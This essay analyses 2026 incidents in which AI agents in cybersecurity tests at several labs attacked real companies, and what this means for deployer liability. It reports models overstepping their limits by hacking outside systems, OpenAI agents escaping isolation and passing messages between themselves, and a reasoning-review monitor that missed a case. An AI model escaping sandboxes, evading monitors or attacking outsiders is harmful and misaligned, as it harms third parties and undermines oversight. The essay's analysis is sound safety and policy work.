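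Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how cybersecurity tests went wrong at Irregular, an outside company that runs them. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access on. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack. In one exercise, the target was a fictional company that shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company.

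Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May for much the same reasons. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the same security issues had led to incidents with other firms' models. Meta also blamed a testing partner's error for giving its model unintended internet access, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (CP24, 2026).

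OpenAI's incident was more alarming. Its models used previously unknown software flaws to escape an environment the company had tested. Agents that were supposed to work separately also found a way to leave each other messages sharing what they had learned. They then entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw some of this behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but that the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI had not extended the monitoring of its internal coding agents to these tests. It later found that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

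| Firm | When the public learned | What failed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Isolation, and the response to early warnings | Stronger isolation, compulsory monitoring and clearer rules on who can stop a test |
| Anthropic | July, with a fourth case in September | Internet access left open, vague instructions and too little live monitoring | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, and new rules for outside testers |
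| Meta | August | Internet access left open | Irregular says it fixed all known issues on its side |
| Google | September | Internet access left open, and a name shared with a real company | Google worked with Irregular on changes to its tests |

The known damage was limited. Google said its incidents harmed none of the three companies, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In Anthropic's most serious case by impact, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. But the organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions, so a lack of complaints is not good evidence that a test was safe.

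These incidents count against the fourth premise because some of the missing precautions would have taken little effort. Someone could have checked before each test that the internet connection was off, and told the model in a few sentences which systems it must leave alone. Anthropic wrote that some of the solutions might be "simple fixes". The leading firms have more expertise than almost anyone and had been recommending isolation to everyone else, yet they had lagged together, and Anthropic found that its own tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

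The evidence is weaker for the products that customers use. OpenAI found that a model's rate of trying to compromise infrastructure in similar tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic found that the safeguards against hacking in one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents the company had studied closely. A firm can therefore be careless when testing agents while taking much better precautions for its customers.

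### How Anthropic's account changed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It withdrew that explanation in September because the explanation had relied too much on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers reran the most worrying case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

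Anthropic's first search had also missed an incident from January. The company found the missing records in August while assembling material for METR, then widened its search from about 141,000 test records to 481 million. It found no further cases of similar severity. The correction supports both sides of the argument about self-assessment. Anthropic first judged its own work too leniently, but it published a harsher judgement within weeks, and an outside review helped uncover the missed case.

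OpenAI also let outsiders examine its models' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the work for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Google, by contrast, has said it doesn't regard its own incidents as misalignment. That may be right, since Gemini reportedly stopped once it identified the companies as real, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to want a second opinion.

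### Whether other organisations copied the changes

Anthropic openly followed OpenAI in one respect when it began to search its own test records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It then encouraged other AI companies to do the same. By the end of August, METR (2026) had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, though it might have run the scan even without Anthropic's encouragement.

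The practice of disclosing incidents promptly spread less widely. Irregular says it notified the relevant firms in late July. Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, about seven weeks later, and The Wall Street Journal broke the story.

The best evidence that a precaution spread comes from Anthropic's new rules for outside testers. The company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests them with reduced safeguards to commit to the rules. Testers must check the isolation before each test, confirm that the exercise has a solution, state the limits as instructions and monitor the test. Outside tests have since resumed with these practices. This fits the second premise, because a leading firm named specific practices and made other companies' work depend on them. A tester that works for several AI companies may well use the same procedures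 for all of them.

These rules have spread to testing companies but not to hotels or agent makers. Anthropic exempts customers that use models with the normal safeguards. It plans to write similar practices for partners that use Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both extended their monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's system automatically blocks the action and ends the task, then alerts a person. The firms may have reached the same idea separately, since each had just discovered the same gap.

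Monitoring could become a shared weakness. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it missed the most worrying of the incidents because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitor reliably caught that case. If every firm relied only on monitors that review reasoning afterwards, a model that made the same mistake about its situation could get past them all.

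### Whether the incidents raise the standard for every deployer

Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that OpenAI's incident will make this kind of harm seem foreseeable, so people will expect any company that uses advanced agents to take reasonable protective measures. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and suggests that companies document how they control the risk.

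Part of this argument is sound. A company that lets an agent act on the internet can no longer claim that nobody imagined the agent might attack a stranger's computer. But negligence also depends on how likely the harm was and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

Suppose a hotel chain could pay $1,000 a year to limit the web addresses its booking agent can contact. The limit would remove 80% of the risk that the agent does $1 million of damage to an outsider.

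| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected loss | Saved by the limit | Worth $1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $80 | No |
| 1 in 500 | $2,000 | $1,600 | Yes |

The chain can't tell from the 2026 incidents which row it is in. The models in those tests were told to hack something and ran without their usual safeguards, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A booking agent has a harmless task and keeps its safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's measurements also suggest this.

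The lawyers' argument is much stronger against a company that gives an agent powerful credentials and lets it work overnight, or one that turns off safeguards to get more done. It also applies to companies that pay someone else to set up an agent. Anthropic and Irregular each had experts, but neither checked that the other had closed the connection. A deployer that never asks its supplier what an agent can reach is making the same mistake, and it has less excuse because the mistake is now public.

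The incidents could also weaken a defence based on the leading firms' practice. If an agent maker says it tested its product as Anthropic did in early 2026, the claimant can quote Anthropic's explanation of why that testing was not enough.

### What most deployers do

Most deployers are probably far behind the leading firms. In the survey that Trout and colleagues cite, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. "Mature" might mean a tested shutdown procedure at one company and an unread policy at another, and businesses are more likely to overstate their maturity than understate it. The survey covers what companies say about their management, so it can't show how often their agents cause harm.

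The figure still matters to the fourth premise because it means "common practice" could be two very different things. A court that looked at what most deployers do might accept very little care, while one that looked at what the leading firms advise might find that about four businesses in five fall short, including some whose agents could hardly hurt anyone. A veterinary clinic with no formal governance may be careful enough if its agent can only book appointments, but a bank whose agent can send customers' money abroad needs much more, even if most other banks have nothing better.
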